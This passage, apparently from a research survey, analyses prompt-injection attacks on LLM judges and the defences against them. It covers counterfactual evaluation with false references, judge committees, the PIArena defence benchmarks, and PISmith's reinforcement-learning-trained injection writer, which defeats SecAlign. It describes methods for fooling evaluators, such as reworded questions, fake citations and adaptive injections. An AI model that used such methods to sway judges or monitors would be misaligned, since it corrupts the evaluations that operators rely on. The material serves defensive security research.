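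The method works badly when a request has no single right answer. On tasks with precise formatting instructions, Kev-4B chose correctly 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

These accuracy figures come from clean answers. The second judge still reads the candidates, so an injection can mislead it. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) showed that even a judge with the true answer can accept a response that contains no answer. The response used in the attack only reworded the question, yet GPT-4o accepted it in 95.8% of cases and o1 in 99.8%. This was partly because the prompt told the judge to accept any input that "aligns with the question", which a reworded question arguably does.

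Their defence has the judge assess the same response again against a deliberately false reference answer. If the true answer is Salt Lake City, the false one might be "penguin".

| Accepted with the true reference | Accepted with the false reference | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Correct answer |
| Yes | Yes | Attack |
| No | Either | Wrong answer |

Liu and colleagues call an attack blind if the verdict doesn't depend on the true answer. For any two references a₁ and a₂,

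P(judge accepts | question, response, a₁) = P(judge accepts | question, response, a₂)

Call this probability p, and suppose the two verdicts are independent. The attack gets through only if the judge accepts the response the first time and rejects it the second time, which happens with probability

p × (1 − p)

This is at most 25%, and close to zero for an attack that nearly always works. An attack that works about half the time is the hardest to detect.

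The results for GPT-3.5 fit this formula well. It accepted 61.8% of the attacks with the true reference, so the formula predicts that 23.6% would get past both tests. The reported detection rates imply that about 21% did. For Mistral-7B, the formula predicts 17%, but about 43% got through. Its verdict on the same response seems to have changed with the reference or with the wording of the second prompt.

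On 600 questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack, the combined method classified 96% to 99% of responses correctly with o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It needs a second call to the model, and it lowered the share of correct answers that GPT-4o accepted from 97.8% to 94.7%. Small models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 89.3% of correct answers before the second test and 20.2% after it, partly because it sometimes failed to give a usable verdict.

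An operator could adapt this idea to a judge that chooses among candidates. The judge would be given an unrelated question and asked to compare the suspect candidate with a good answer to it. An honest candidate should lose, so a win would expose an attack that works on any question. None of the experiments described here tried this. The test wouldn't catch a fake citation, which only helps a candidate that answers the right question.

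### Committees of judges

A committee helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose an injection fools each of three judges with probability q, independently of the others. It wins a majority vote with probability

3q² × (1 − q) + q³

If an injection fools each of three judges 20% of the time, and does so independently, it wins their majority vote about 10% of the time. If it fools all three on the same questions, it still wins 20% of the time. When an injection fools each judge more than half the time, independent voting makes it more likely to succeed. An injection that fools each judge 87% of the time would win the majority vote 95% of the time.

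Asking one model several times gives very little independence. Xin and colleagues' reviewer gives each paper four ratings, as a conference with four reviewers would. In 140 papers on which their defence worked, the standard deviation among the four ratings averaged 0.88 without an attack and 0.09 with one. In most of the attacked papers, all four ratings were the same, usually a 6, the lowest rating needed for acceptance. The written reviews stayed about as varied as they were without an attack.

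Such close agreement could be a warning sign, but honest reviewers sometimes agree too, and these 140 papers were not a random sample. SafeReview restored the standard deviation to 0.78.

Using different models should help more, but they can share weaknesses. JudgeDeceiver's sequences transferred between several model families, and fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for each of the four frontier judges that Subramanian tested.

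Some operators use a cheap judge first and send only uncertain cases to a stronger one. On LLMBar, a typed decision model that passed 17% of cases to Opus 5.5 matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7% at about a fifth of the cost. But an injection that makes the cheap judge confidently wrong would keep the case from reaching Opus.

### Adaptive attacks

Researchers have tested these defences on different tasks, and only some of the tests involve a choice among candidates.

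| Tested on | Defences |
| --- | --- |
| Judges that choose between candidates | Closing instructions, warnings, position swaps, checklists |
| Responses altered to win such a choice | Known-answer checks, perplexity filters |
| Judges that assess one answer at a time | SafeReview, counterfactual evaluation |
| Question answering, summaries, code and agents | SecAlign and the other defences in the next table |

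The strongest adaptive tests are in the last group. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on 13 datasets, using a fixed combination of handwritten tricks and an adaptive attack that revises the injection in response to the defended system's output. ASR here is the share of cases in which the model carried out the attacker's task. The last column comes from a separate test on one dataset, where the attacker added false information to lead the model to a wrong answer.

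| Defence | Performance without attack | Fixed attack ASR | Adaptive attack ASR | False information ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% | 81% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% | 67% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 58% | 78% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% | 82% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 45% | 44% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 92% | 74% |
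| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% | 81% |

PISanitizer looks nearly perfect against the fixed attack but fails in 86% of cases against the adaptive one. Attention Tracker blocks almost all attacks, but it also blocks most legitimate work. SecAlign++ has the best balance between security and usefulness, although it performs much worse than the undefended model when there is no attack. Some of that gap may come from a difference in the underlying models, since SecAlign++ appears to be an 8-billion-parameter model and the undefended one was Qwen3-4B.

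A stronger attack also defeated SecAlign. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write injections, without access to the defended model's weights. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B on the same 13 datasets, the fixed combination succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 87% for a single attempt by PISmith. With ten attempts, at least one worked in nearly every case. The attacking model had trained on only 100 examples from one dataset, and adding 200 examples from two others raised its single-attempt success rate to 99%.

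Yin and colleagues also tested seven other defences, and none combined good performance on clean input with strong resistance to PISmith. More capable models can resist for longer and still be vulnerable. On AgentDojo, a test in which agents use email, banking and other tools, PISmith initially succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 24% of single attempts. More varied training raised PISmith's success rate to 52%.

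PISmith learns only from whether each attempt succeeds, and a judge's verdict gives an attacker about the same information. Someone who could submit thousands of answers to a judge, or to a copy of it, could therefore try the same approach. A job applicant with one submission would have to rely on an attack trained on another model, which might not transfer.

The false-information results may be the closest to judging, because a model that answers questions from a document, like a judge, can't simply ignore the attacker's text. With SecAlign++, the adaptive attack succeeded in 21% of cases, but false information succeeded in 58%. PIGuard, which looks for injected instructions, had no effect on false information.
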